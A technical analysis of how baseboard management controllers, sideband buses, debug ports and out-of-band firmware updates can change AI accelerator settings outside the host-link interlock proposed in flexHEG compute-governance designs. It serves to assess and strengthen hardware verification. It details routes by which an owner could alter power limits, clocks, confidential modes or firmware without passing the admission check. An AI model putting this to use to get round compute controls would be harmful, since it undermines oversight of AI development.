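# Management and debug paths that bypass admission control on AI accelerators

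## What does admission control at the host link leave uncovered?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, together with its memory and circuit board. NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. A general-purpose processor in the same server, called the host, sends the accelerator programs and data over a high-speed connection, the host link, and collects the results. On most servers that link is PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for add-in cards, and on some it is a version of NVLink, NVIDIA's own faster connection.

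Training a leading AI model takes thousands of accelerators, and few companies can make them. Researchers in AI governance have therefore looked for ways to enforce rules in the hardware, such as a limit on the computation used for one model. Several of their proposals rely on admission control, which checks each program or firmware image against a policy before the accelerator may run it. The host link is the obvious place for this check because the programs arrive there.

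Accelerators also have connections that bypass the host link. Data-centre staff use some of them to read temperatures, install firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), cap power draw and restart machines that have hung. Chip engineers use others for testing and debugging. Depending on the product, these connections can be used to change an accelerator's configuration state, meaning the firmware versions, clock speeds, power limits, partitioning (the division of one chip into isolated parts) and security modes in force. A check on the host link doesn't cover these connections, so an operator whose programs all pass the check may still be able to alter the machine they run on.

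### What an admission check examines

Three kinds of traffic enter an accelerator over the host link: programs, data and commands. A developer defines a model in a software framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the work into kernels, short programs that each perform an operation such as a matrix multiplication. The data includes training examples, model weights and users' requests. The commands come from the driver, the host software that operates the accelerator, and they reserve memory, start kernels or change settings. On NVIDIA GPUs, a small processor inside the chip receives the driver's messages. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) quotes a description according to which this processor "has full access to everything in the GPU".

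In the simplest check, the device would hold each incoming program in a buffer and compute its hash, a short fingerprint of its exact bytes. It would release the program to the accelerator if the hash was on an approved list or carried an approver's digital signature, and block the program otherwise.

A list of approved programs reveals little about a training run as a whole, so Petrie and Aarne favour a more ambitious check. The developer declares every operation and every movement of data, either in advance or as each one happens. The checking device recomputes a random share of the results to confirm that the declarations are true, then tests the declared workload against the rules. At roughly ten kernels per second and one kilobyte per kernel, each accelerator generates 10 kilobytes of records a second. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators generates a gigabyte a second, which is too much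 for every device to keep its own full copy.

### The flexHEG proposal

One of the most detailed designs of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), conceived by David Dalrymple (davidad). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned a three-part report on it, dated April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents the idea and its uses, and *Technical Options* covers the engineering. FlexHEG is meant to let rival states or companies prove claims about their AI development without revealing how they do it. For instance, a developer could show that training a model took less than a given number of floating-point operations (FLOP). The hardware could also enforce a rule by refusing to run anything that would break it.

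The design has a guarantee processor, an auxiliary chip that outsiders can audit. It monitors how the accelerator is used and decides whether that use complies with the rules. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, enough to double-check one of the GPU's 192 main computing units. The processor would accept new rules only when a set number of named parties had signed them.

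A secure enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor and the accelerator. It is a physical barrier that either leaves evidence of tampering or responds immediately by erasing keys or destroying the chip. Such enclosures already protect cryptographic hardware. Petrie and Aarne judge that the best ones are very hard to defeat, but that a state could probably do it.

They call a flexHEG component placed directly on the data path an interlock. The idea is older than the 2025 report. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) lists an "accelerator interlock" that executable instructions must pass through. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe it as blocking any instruction that the secure processor (their earlier name for the guarantee processor) has not marked as permitted.

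The adversary here is the accelerator's owner. Petrie and Aarne consider companies that would cheat if they expected to escape detection, and states that might break a treaty openly and assign thousands of specialists to the job. In the recorded talk *flexHEG*, Davidad says limits on use must hold "regardless of what the owner tries to do". The owner, or a cloud company acting for the owner, usually also runs the server's management system and holds its passwords. Petrie and Aarne list six types of attack: firmware flaws, errors in the rule logic, physical tampering, planted backdoors, secret changes to how a cluster is wired, and attacks on the system that authorises devices. A valid management command from a properly authorised administrator fits none of these well. Their list is open-ended, so the omission does not imply that such commands are harmless.

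### Is the interlock the only way in?

The case for the interlock rests on its position. Petrie and Aarne write that, as the "only path for data and instructions to enter the accelerator", it could robustly monitor or control what goes in. It could then treat the accelerator as a black box, so nobody would need to understand or trust the chip's internals. This would make it quicker to adapt the system to new chips and would spare chip designers from sharing their secrets. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, likewise says in its summary of the design that the interlock permits verification "without needing to trust the rest of the hardware stack".

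The premise is coherent as a requirement for a future machine but wrong as a description of existing servers. The evidence is in the same report, whose appendix on data-centre hardware mentions an out-of-band management network, separate from the networks that carry AI workloads, which supports physical monitoring through a baseboard management controller. Petrie and Aarne return to management hardware when they consider which existing components could do the guarantee processor's job. They object that a management module is off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily falsify its readings. In that discussion they assess the module as a place to take measurements and do not consider whether commands could enter the accelerator through it.

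The sentence could still be true if "data and instructions" means only the workload (the kernels and the numbers they process), since an interlock could be the only path for those. But this reading weakens the black-box argument, because what a black box does with a permitted kernel also depends on settings that arrive by another route.

The version that could arrive soonest is even weaker. Once a manufacturer starts work, building flexHEG into new accelerators would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware at the frontier. Petrie and Aarne want deployment by 2027, so they recommend modifying the network interface controller (NIC), which connects a server to the rest of its cluster. This interlock would not be on the host link, because a NIC handles traffic between servers. Kernels sent from a host processor to a GPU in the same server and NVLink traffic between GPUs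 need not pass through it.

To compensate, the NIC could read the accelerator's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might falsify the readings, and that NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's code and data from the machine's operator, currently blocks direct memory access by third-party devices. Judging from the layout, a retrofit also inherits whatever management wiring the server already has, though the proposal does not say so.

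The secure enclosure alone does not block the management path. Its sensors detect intrusion, such as a break in a conductive mesh, but a management cable passes through a deliberate opening, so commands sent along it don't trigger the sensors. Petrie and Aarne leave open whether the enclosure should surround a chip, a board, a server tray or a whole rack. If it surrounds only the chip, the wires from the management controller cross the boundary. If it surrounds the tray, the controller is inside, but its network cable still crosses the boundary. In both cases, a path remains unless someone removes or guards that connection.

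### The connections into one accelerator

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer that monitors and controls a server. It has its own processor and firmware, usually has its own network port, and keeps working when the host has crashed or is switched off. It reaches other components largely over sideband buses such as I2C and SMBus, which are slow connections that run alongside the high-speed ones.

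Commands can reach an accelerator by two routes. In-band commands come from software on the host and travel over the host link. Out-of-band commands arrive through a management or debug connection, independently of the host's operating system. The same change, such as a new power limit, may be possible by either route.

In NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, each compute tray holds two boards, and each board carries two GPUs and a host processor. NVLink connects every GPU in the rack to every other through separate switch trays. NICs connect to the wider cluster, and a BMC connects to the management network. Petrie and Aarne describe this layout but do not trace the small wires that end at the accelerator itself. The table adds those wires based on general server engineering, and the details vary by product.

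| Connection | What it carries | Named in the 2025 proposal? | Covered by a check on the host link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host link | Programs, data and driver commands | Yes | Yes |
| Accelerator-to-accelerator links | Intermediate results and other data shared between chips | Yes | No, unless the interlock spans these links too |
| Sideband bus | Sensor readings out, management commands in | The BMC is; its wiring to the accelerator is not | No |
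| Firmware flash | The code that the accelerator loads at start-up | Firmware is; the memory chip that stores it is not | Only for updates that arrive in-band |
| Debug port, usually JTAG | Test commands and, if enabled, access to the chip's internal state | No | No |
| Reset and power pins | Electrical power, and signals to start, stop or restart | Power-cycling is; the pins are not | No |

Besides its high-speed lanes, the standard PCIe card connector has contacts for an SMBus, a reset signal and, optionally, JTAG. An interlock on the host link that filtered only the lanes would not intercept signals on those contacts.

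A slow link can still be important. An H100, the NVIDIA GPU that preceded Blackwell, can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. A common I2C bus runs at 400 kilobits a second, more than two million times slower than the PCIe link. That is too slow for a training run's traffic, but it is enough for a command to raise a power limit, which is only a few bytes long.

Operators cannot simply disconnect the management and debug paths, because staff need a way to diagnose and restart a machine whose host no longer responds. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, or between eight and nine a day, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues. Petrie and Aarne also require that flexHEG not significantly impede development or debugging.

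The proposed method of counting FLOP depends on the last row of the table. At the start of a workload, each accelerator is to be switched off long enough for its memory to lose its contents, and the interlock then starts counting from zero. The count is reliable only if this power cycle actually clears the memory. If a controller that the owner commands sends the restart signal, the guarantee processor needs independent evidence that the memory was cleared.

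### Unapproved programs and altered conditions

Someone could break a rule by running a forbidden program, or by running an approved program under conditions that the approval did not assume. What the accelerator does depends on the program, its data and the accelerator's configuration state. A check on the host link examines only the program and data, along with any in-band commands that would alter the configuration. It can catch a forbidden program, but it misses an out-of-band change that alters only the configuration. The approved program's hash stays the same after such a change, though the program may now run faster, on different firmware, or with a protection switched off.

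Petrie and Aarne warn that "untrusted internal accelerator state that influences the computation result" would make their checks difficult. The warning covers only part of *c*. By recomputing a sample of the results, the guarantee processor could detect firmware that altered the arithmetic. Recomputing would not reveal a higher clock speed, because the same multiplication has the same answer at any speed, and it would not reveal that someone had turned off a security mode.

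Firmware is both a condition under which other programs run and a set of instructions itself, so new firmware that arrives through the BMC contradicts the "only path" premise even on the narrow reading. The chip's own defences limit the damage. With Secure Boot, a device runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection rejects versions older than a stored minimum. The manufacturer's signature shows where the code came from, but not whether the parties to an agreement have approved that version.

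In the proposal, Petrie and colleagues use "configuration verification" to mean proving which flexHEG devices share a network and how much bandwidth leads out of their cluster. It does not cover clocks, power limits or firmware versions.

### Later versions and prototypes

The April 2025 reports appear to be the latest full statement of the design. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a July survey of verification mechanisms, still cites the 2025 work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the guarantee processor much as the 2025 reports do, saying that it monitors all instructions and data transfers to and from the chip.

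No 2026 prototype of the interlock seems to be public. The 2024 interim report describes a proof of concept, then in development, that would cost under $5,000 per unit and was not intended to meet the full security requirements. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention a year later measures the accelerator's power consumption but does not control what enters it. IFP proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype.

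The plans also omit management paths. They are not among the six components in Davidad's talk or the four in IFP's summary, and none of the four research projects in the 2025 roadmap covers them. Petrie and colleagues (2024) come closest, requiring that the secure processor contain no "debugging logic that could be exploited". That requirement applies only to the processor doing the checking, not the accelerator it checks.

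Other recent proposals put the control elsewhere and so cover different connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) relies on network taps that record fingerprints of the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. The taps would detect a changed power limit only through its effect on that traffic. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for controlling a chip's AI performance continuously in hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread thousands of security blocks through the accelerator, so that the lock sits behind every connector in the table, not just one. That would require the cooperation of the leading chip designers and years of manufacturing, and a debug port with enough access to the chip's internals might still reach the blocks.

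## What can a management controller change on an accelerator?

A power cap limits how many watts a GPU may draw. As the GPU nears the limit, its power controller lowers the clock speed and voltage, so a program runs slower under a tighter cap. Because operators set caps routinely and several manufacturers publish instructions, a cap is a convenient example for tracing an administrator's request to the chip. The same path carries commands for clocks, partitioning, memory error correction and security modes.

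### One power cap, step by step

The administrator's request usually starts in Redfish, a standard from the industry body DMTF that lets software read and change a server's settings through web requests to its BMC. For its DGX servers, NVIDIA has a program called Domain Power Service that divides the available power among machines. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes the requests it sends. The service logs in to the BMC with a user name and password and receives a session token, which it attaches to later requests. On a DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, it then specifies one GPU and its new power limit. In NVIDIA's example, the allowed range is 200 to 1,000 watts and the default is 700. The BMC accepts a request for 700 watts and rejects one for 50 as out of range.

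The method for the previous generation, the DGX H100 and H200, is less direct. The service creates a power budget for the whole server and divides it among the processors, the memory and the GPUs. In one example, the server maximum is 10,200 watts and the GPU limit is 5,600 watts, or 700 watts for each of the eight GPUs.

IPMI, the older management interface, can do the same job. Lenovo's *GPU power capping settings (trained technician only)* covers a server with four GPUs per tray. The technician sends the BMC a Lenovo-specific command that caps all four GPUs at 700, 600 or 500 watts, waits 30 to 50 seconds, and reads the value back. If the value is wrong, the technician cycles the power and checks again.

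Once the BMC has accepted a request, it has to get the new limit to the GPU. Large AI servers often mount eight accelerators on one shared baseboard. In *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, Blocker, Bodner and colleagues from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google expect such a board to have its own management controller with a Redfish interface. (OCP is the Open Compute Project, through which data-centre companies share hardware designs.) On such a server, the main BMC passes the request to the baseboard's controller, which translates it into a message for the GPU.

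In NVIDIA's software, a background program called the NVIDIA System Management Daemon, or nsmd, communicates with the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *nsmd*, of which Google hosts a public copy, the program finds devices that can receive management messages, collects their readings and publishes them on D-Bus, a channel that programs on the controller use to exchange data. The Redfish server reads them from D-Bus. It sends a new power limit through D-Bus to nsmd, which passes it to the GPU.

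The message uses MCTP, the Management Component Transport Protocol. Each MCTP packet has a short header that includes a one-byte number for the destination and another for the source. The packet carries a command in NVIDIA's own format. NVIDIA's *Overview of nsmtool*, the guide to a command-line tool that runs on the BMC, shows the command's fields as message type, command, length and payload. The format has no field for a password, signature or user name. The administrator's session token stops at the Redfish server, so the GPU receives no evidence of who requested the command.

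The payload of a power-limit command specifies the limit, the action to take, how long the setting should last and the number of watts. The payload and NVIDIA's header take up about 17 bytes. Routing and bus fields bring the total to fewer than 30 bytes, which even a slow sideband bus can carry in less than a millisecond.

Management firmware inside the GPU decodes the message and returns a code for success or failure. NVIDIA's header file defining these commands distinguishes one-shot from persistent limits. When the BMC later queries the limit, the GPU returns the persistent limit requested, the one-shot limit requested and the limit enforced. These can differ, so a log of requests alone would not prove which limit was in force, and an auditor would want the enforced limit.

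### What the bus checks

Messages on a sideband bus usually travel over I2C or its close relative SMBus. I2C uses two shared wires, one for the clock and one for data. The device that starts an exchange, called the controller, sends a seven-bit address followed by one bit that means read or write. The device with that address acknowledges by pulling the data wire low for one clock tick, and the bytes follow, each with its own acknowledgement. Seven bits allow 128 addresses, of which the standard reserves 16. SMBus keeps this scheme and adds standard command formats, time-outs and an optional checksum.

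A basic I2C write contains the recipient's address but not the sender's. MCTP over SMBus adds source fields, but the sender fills them in and nothing in the packet proves they are true. The checksum catches errors caused by electrical noise, but it uses no secret key, so any device can compute a valid one. A component that can drive the bus could therefore issue a well-formed command, and the GPU could not determine from the packet alone whether the BMC had sent it. A basic bus relies for protection on the difficulty of attaching to its wires or taking over a chip that is already attached.

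Manufacturers can add authentication with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), another DMTF standard, which runs over MCTP and lets one component request a certificate and signed firmware measurements from another. Version 0.5 of the specification by Blocker and colleagues requires SPDM, but only for the BMC to authenticate the accelerator. It requires support for certificates, challenges and fresh signed measurements, but not SPDM's optional features for authenticating the requester or protecting later messages. An accelerator can therefore comply while accepting commands from a BMC that has not authenticated itself. Some products may go further, but a buyer could not infer that from compliance.

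### Management traffic inside PCIe

MCTP defines messages that can travel over several kinds of wiring, including SMBus, the newer and faster I3C bus, and PCIe. DMTF's *MCTP and PLDM Enhacements for OCP Use Cases* describes the working group behind MCTP as providing "inside the box" communication between a platform's components. On PCIe, an MCTP packet travels as a vendor-defined message, a packet type that the PCIe standard leaves for manufacturers' own uses, and shares the lanes that carry programs and data.

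A management command sent over the host link as a vendor-defined message is still out-of-band, because the BMC issues it. An interlock on that link would receive the packet but would still need to recognise it. If the interlock examined only kernels and driver commands and forwarded everything else, the management command would get through. If it discarded every vendor-defined message, it would also disable any monitoring that relied on them. On a server that uses both SMBus and the host link for management, cutting the SMBus wires does not end management access.

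Software on the host can also use the management path. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* describes an internal network between the host and the BMC on the DGX B300, as an alternative to sending Redfish traffic outside the machine. A host program that has a BMC password can use this network to request a change, which the BMC then carries out. Because the driver isn't involved, a check that looks only for driver commands on the host link would miss the request.

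### Which settings the controller can read and write

NVIDIA's public command list, with copyright dates of 2023 and 2024, covers much more than power. The table below combines that list with the DGX guides and a companion header file that defines configuration commands. "No product named" means the command appears in NVIDIA's code but isn't linked to any GPU generation.

| Setting | Can the BMC read it? | Can the BMC change it? | Products named in public documentation |
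|---|---|---|---|
| GPU power limit | Yes | Yes | B200, GB200, B300 and GB300 for each GPU; H100 and H200 through a server budget |
| Power limit for a module of several GPUs | Yes | Yes | GB200 |
| Workload power profile | Yes | Yes | B200, GB200, B300, GB300 |
| Lowest and highest clock speed, for graphics cores and memory | Yes | Yes | No product named |
| Partitioning (MIG mode) | Yes | Yes | No product named |
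| Memory error correction | Yes | Yes | No product named |
| Confidential mode | Yes | Yes | No product named |
| Simulated faults, for testing | Yes | Yes | No product named |
| Power and restart, for the whole server | Yes | Yes | B300 |
| Temperature and energy use | Yes | No | B200, GB200 |
| Driver version | Yes | No | No product named |

A workload power profile is a preset that adjusts the GPU's power behaviour for a type of job. The GPU reports which profiles the BMC has requested and which are in force, as it does for power limits. The GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs and host processors in the NVL72 rack, has a module power limit that lets an operator manage several chips as one unit. In NVIDIA's example, this limit can range from 1,500 to 3,000 watts.

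The partitioning command takes only a mode, so it can switch MIG on or off but cannot set partition sizes. Error correction detects and repairs flipped bits in memory, and a BMC can turn it on or off and read the error counts. The command list also has controls for "power smoothing", which reduces abrupt swings in power draw, and for a scaling factor that limits peak power.

A controller can use the fault commands to make a GPU simulate memory, PCIe, NVLink or thermal errors, as well as false signals on its input pins. Engineers use this to check that their monitoring works. An inspector who took the GPU's temperature readings or error counts as evidence would want to know that fault simulation was off at the time.

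The rows without a product name are the weakest part of the table. The management software first queries each device for the commands it supports, so a command's presence in the code doesn't mean that every GPU accepts it. The documents that would settle which GPUs accept which commands are not public. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists an out-of-band management specification for eight-GPU boards of the Hopper generation (the H100's), a GB200 firmware specification and a telemetry catalogue, but gives only their document numbers on NVOnline, NVIDIA's partner portal. The nsmtool guide refers readers to a base specification on NVIDIA's SharePoint site.

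So an outsider can learn the commands' names and much of their format, but not the conditions under which a GPU executes them. An outsider also can't tell whether a GPU would change its partitioning while a job was running, whether any command requires proof of the sender's identity, or which settings survive a restart. An engineer designing an admission scheme would need all three answers for each product.

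OpenBMC, the open-source firmware that many BMCs run, gives a narrower view. NVIDIA engineers began adding GPU support to it in May 2025. The project's history shows that changes made between September 2025 and January 2026 added readings such as the driver version, PCIe error counts and the GPU's default boost clock (2,430 MHz in one test). OpenBMC also defines codes in the OCP message format for reading the minimum and maximum clocks.

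A BMC running only this code might offer an administrator fewer controls than NVIDIA's own software. Because only the BMC's software would impose this limit, someone who installed different software on the same BMC could still send the GPU NVIDIA's other commands.

### Two routes to the same setting

Most administrators are more familiar with NVIDIA's in-band tools, which normally work through the driver and the host link. The command-line program nvidia-smi "provides monitoring and management capabilities" on operating systems that NVIDIA's driver supports, and the NVML library gives other programs the same functions. According to NVIDIA's *Management Library NVML*, the library can turn error correction on or off and control whether programs may run on the GPU. NVIDIA's *Device Commands* includes functions that set clock speeds.

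Both NVML and the BMC can therefore change clock speeds and error correction. A record of driver calls would miss changes made through the BMC, and a record kept by the BMC would miss commands from nvidia-smi. To know the configuration, an inspector has to read it from the GPU or monitor both routes.

A tool's route is not always clear from its name. NVIDIA's firmware tool nvfwupd can run on the host and connect to the BMC over the internal network described above. Domain Power Service runs elsewhere in the data centre, and nsmtool runs on the BMC itself.

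The BMC has more control than host software because NVIDIA's configuration commands let it decide, feature by feature, what host software may change. The list has 24 entries, including power limits, clock limits, error correction, memory frequency, NVLink and confidential mode. For each one, the BMC can permit or forbid changes that last until a reset and changes that persist. It can set a separate rule for requests that arrive through Data Object Exchange, a PCIe mailbox for structured messages. NVML also has a restriction, but it separates ordinary users of the host from administrators.

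This arrangement is useful to a cloud company that rents out whole machines. The customer controls the operating system, so the company cannot rely on the driver to enforce anything, but it can still use the BMC to stop the customer from raising a power limit. NVIDIA documents a similar feature more openly for its BlueField network cards. BMC administrators get a "restricted" preset for the host, with individual settings for firmware updates, access to flash memory and resets.

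The same hierarchy is a problem in a governance scheme, where the owner is the one who might cheat. An interlock that blocked every in-band clock change would achieve little if the owner could make the change from the BMC. The BMC can also set a device to reject firmware updates, configuration changes or both, but the same command can set the protection to "none". NVIDIA's public code does not show whether a GPU requires anything more than a valid message before it removes the protection.

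### Other manufacturers

AMD publishes more about its Alveo data-centre accelerators, which include the V70, a card for running trained AI models. AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC* describes a small "satellite controller" on the card that exchanges messages with the server's BMC over the SMBus contacts of the PCIe edge connector. The card accepts both AMD's own I2C protocol and the Platform Level Data Model (PLDM), a DMTF standard for reading sensors, operating controls and updating firmware. AMD's Instinct GPUs, which compete with NVIDIA's for training large models, are a separate product line and may not use this design.

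Lenovo's *GPU OAM power capping settings (trained technician only)* describes a very similar IPMI procedure for the GPU modules in the SD650-I V3, a server with Intel GPUs. The cap works only if the server's BMC and a second controller, which Lenovo abbreviates as AMC, each run at least a stated firmware version. A firmware update can therefore add a control to a machine after it has been inspected, with no change to the hardware, so an inventory of writable settings is valid only for the firmware versions it was based on.

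Power controls vary even within one company's products. On Hewlett Packard Enterprise's liquid-cooled Cray machines, each server's controller offers Redfish controls for the power of the server and its accelerator cards, according to HPE's *Liquid Cooled Node Card Power Management*. On HPE's standard rack servers, an administrator can generally limit only the whole server's power, according to *Standard Rack Node Power Management*. Whole-server limits are common. Lenovo, for instance, documents them through DCMI, an extension of IPMI for data centres. Such a limit may still slow the accelerators, but the administrator cannot apply it to just one of them.

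Google appears not to have published a comparable command list for its TPUs. One of its engineers co-wrote the OCP specification, which suggests an interest in common interfaces but does not show which commands a TPU accepts.

That specification requires far fewer controls than NVIDIA lists. A power cap is mandatory for the whole card and optional for each chip on it, and the management controller must support a reset and a return to default settings. The minimum controls do not include clocks, partitioning or security modes, although manufacturers can add commands in a vendor-defined format. In April 2026, reviewers were commenting on a draft of the next version, *GPU Accelerator Mgmt Interfaces Spec v1.1*, which John Leung of Intel had submitted. One reviewer asked for evidence that multi-accelerator boards need an MCTP interface in addition to Redfish.

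### Why operators keep the path open

Cooling is the most constant use. The BMC controls the server's fans, so it needs accelerator temperatures even when the host is busy or has crashed. Blocker and colleagues call for temperature and power readings every second. They also provide a way to group sensors into a "cooling domain", so that fan-control software can use them without prior knowledge of the hardware. Without these readings, the BMC would have to run the fans harder than necessary or risk overheating the chips.

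The BMC can also help diagnose faults without a working driver, because the GPU can send it NVIDIA's error codes, counts of memory errors and the reasons for any clock slowdown. On request, the BMC can collect a full set of diagnostic logs, which took about 15 minutes in NVIDIA's example for the B300. Operators also want to rehearse failures, and the Open Compute Project's *OCP GPU and Accelerators RAS Requirements* includes a section on the importance of out-of-band error injection.

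To recover from faults, operators need to send commands as well as take readings. Faults interrupted Meta's Llama 3 training run several times a day. Many faults don't require a server restart, but some do. NVIDIA's *Change Log* records that a recent version of NVML added a bus reset and a full system reboot to the recovery actions it can report for a GPU. A hung host cannot reboot itself, but the BMC controls the power separately and can reboot the host without a technician going to the rack.

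When a management controller changes a setting on the accelerator itself, the purpose is most often to manage power. In Lenovo's server, an enclosure can hold four trays, or 16 GPUs, at 700 watts per GPU, with a combined limit of 11.2 kilowatts. At 500 watts per GPU, it can hold six trays, or 24 GPUs, with a combined limit of 12 kilowatts. The operator gets 50% more GPUs for about 7% more GPU power, but each GPU runs more slowly under a heavy load.

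Caps also let an operator shift power between machines. Lowering the eight GPUs of a B200 server from 1,000 to 700 watts each frees 2.4 kilowatts for use elsewhere in the data centre. Sometimes power has to be cut quickly. The B300 guide describes an emergency policy that limits the whole server to 6,000 watts when only two power supplies are working. Eight GPUs at 700 watts would use 5,600 watts, and the fans, drives and other fixed components use about 1,200 in NVIDIA's sample readings. That total is over the limit, so the controller has to cut GPU power to keep the server within its supply.

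Cooling and diagnosis depend mostly on readings, which a read-only connection could provide. Recovery and power management require writes, but only a reset and a power cap, which are much the same controls that the OCP specification makes mandatory. None of these jobs requires a BMC to change partitioning, error correction or a confidential mode during a workload. The best reason to keep such commands is that the owner of a rented machine may need to prepare the hardware between customers without access to the operating system, but no approved program is running at that point.

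## How does new firmware reach an accelerator through the management path?

The management path can replace an accelerator's firmware, as well as adjust running firmware through power caps and partitioning commands. An administrator sends the BMC a package of new images, the BMC passes each image to the right chip, and the chip starts the new code after a reset. Replacing firmware is a bigger problem for admission control than changing a setting, because the firmware determines which settings exist and how the chip enforces them.

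### The firmware on an accelerator board

Many chips on an accelerator board have their own firmware. In the DGX B200, eight GPUs share a tray with the switches that connect them, and an example in NVIDIA's firmware guide for that server lists 34 inventory entries for the tray (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA's guide for the GB200 system lists 20 entries for the equivalent group in a compute tray (NVIDIA, 2025).

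| Firmware | Role | B200 GPU tray | GB200 compute tray | Usual storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware (VBIOS) | Starts the GPU and sets up its memory, clocks and power control | 8 | 4 | Flash chip beside the GPU |
| InfoROM | Holds a GPU board's identity and some settings | 8 | 4 | Small memory on the GPU board |
| Board management controller (HMC) | Passes management commands to the GPUs | 1 | 1 | Flash, plus a separate memory for writable data |
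| FPGA | Programmable logic for signals on the board | 1 | 2 | Flash chip |
| CPLD | Simpler programmable logic, often for power and reset sequences | None listed | 1 | Inside the chip |
| External root of trust (ERoT) | Checks another chip's firmware | 5 | 5 | Not specified in the guides |
| Switches, link and network chips, host processors | Various | 11 | 3 | Varies |

The guides identify few of the memory chips, so the storage column mostly reflects common board design.

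An external root of trust is a small security chip that sits next to the chip it protects. It checks the signature on that chip's firmware and can hold the chip in reset until the check succeeds. The H100 had one for the GPU itself. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* names an update file that refers to the CEC1736, a Microchip security controller. NVIDIA's *Change Log History* identifies the same part as the root of trust for the BMC on its BlueField network cards.

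The two Blackwell inventories list external roots of trust for the board controller, the FPGAs, the switches and the host processors, but none for a GPU. The most likely explanation is that a Blackwell GPU checks its own firmware with a root of trust inside the chip. NVIDIA does distinguish internal roots of trust from external ones in its attestation documents for the GB200's switch trays. If this explanation is right, an outside party could not add a check by replacing or reprogramming a separate security chip next to the GPU.

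### An update on the DGX B200, step by step

The administrator first downloads the firmware from NVIDIA's support portal. The April 2025 release has one package for the motherboard tray and two for the GPU tray. Each package uses the PLDM standard's firmware-update format, which has a header specifying which component each image is for, followed by the images.

The administrator uploads the package to the BMC through Redfish, either directly or with NVIDIA's nvfwupd tool, using a BMC user name and password. The BMC returns a task number for tracking progress. NVIDIA warns operators to stop all GPU activity beforehand, because even running nvidia-smi can prevent the GPU firmware from updating. Although the route is out-of-band, the host's operating system must be running on the GB200 for this part of the update to work.

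The BMC then offers the images to the devices. Under PLDM, a device requests its image in blocks, reports that it has received everything, verifies the image, and applies it. The standard lets the manufacturer decide how the device verifies the image. On the B200, an operator cannot update one GPU alone and must flash the whole GPU tray, which takes just over nine minutes in NVIDIA's example.

The clearest public account of the signature check covers the GB200's NVLink switch tray. According to the overview in NVIDIA's manual for the tray's BMC, the BMC writes the image to a staging area in flash, and the external root of trust validates it before the update continues. An image that fails validation can therefore be written to flash but should never run.

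NVIDIA's guides describe the check on a Blackwell GPU in less detail. They show that one exists, because a failed update can produce a message that "verification" of the GPU's image failed. In NVIDIA's example, the image is genuine but incompatible with the much older version already installed, so this error does not prove that someone tried to load a forgery.

The switch tray's CPLDs are an exception because the tray's host processor updates them directly, without the external root of trust. In one of NVIDIA's methods, the administrator unpacks the signed package and installs the file inside. Once the file is out of the package, only a check by the CPLD itself could detect an altered version, and the manual does not mention such a check.

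Once written, the new image takes effect only after a reset. Restarting the BMC activates the BMC's firmware, and power-cycling the server activates the GPU tray's. New firmware for the B200's external roots of trust and CPLDs takes effect only after the mains power is cut, either by unplugging the power supplies or switching them off at a power distribution unit. The GB200 has a Redfish command that does this remotely.

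Until the new firmware replaces the old, the GB200's status display shows both GPU versions side by side and marks the update as "pending". An inspector who checked only the running version would miss the new one. In rare cases, the B200's inventory can show wrong versions for the GPU tray while the server is starting.

The last step is the background copy, which updates the spare firmware image that components with an external root of trust keep in case the first fails. Some components make this copy automatically, but the administrator has to request it for the B200's host BMC and BIOS. Until the copy finishes, the spare holds the old image, and a component that fell back to it would run firmware that the inventory no longer listed as current. According to NVIDIA's *Background Copy for Targeted Components*, nvfwupd can also make this copy on the GB200 and GB300.

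The procedure has changed little between generations. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* describes the same two methods for both systems, and NVIDIA's guide to the update tool now has a chapter on the Vera Rubin NVL72.

### Secure Boot and rollback protection

To sign an image, the manufacturer computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key. The device holds the matching public key, or a hash of it, usually in fuses, which are bits that a factory can set once and nobody can reset. At each start, code built permanently into the chip checks the first piece of firmware, and that piece checks the next before running it. Changing even one bit of a signed image makes the check fail.

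Devices usually accept several signing keys so that the manufacturer can retire one that has leaked. Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots and other embedded uses, supports 16 keys. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, any of them can sign a boot image, and 15 can be revoked. The Redfish chapter of NVIDIA's BMC manual includes a sample response from the GB200's switch tray in which the BMC's root of trust has 64 key positions, with seven allowed and 57 revoked.

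Secure Boot lets someone install an old release with a known flaw, because the release's signature is still valid. NVIDIA's *bootloader ratcheting*, written for its automotive computers, describes the usual remedy. A fuse stores a minimum version, and the device checks each image's version against it during start-up. When a release fixes a serious flaw, the manufacturer can raise the minimum so that the device rejects all earlier releases.

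That minimum is typically a security version, which is separate from the release number that administrators see. The manufacturer raises it only to block older releases, so many releases can share one value. In the same sample response, the minimum security version for the switch tray's BMC is 1. An operator can upgrade or downgrade to any release that meets the minimum.

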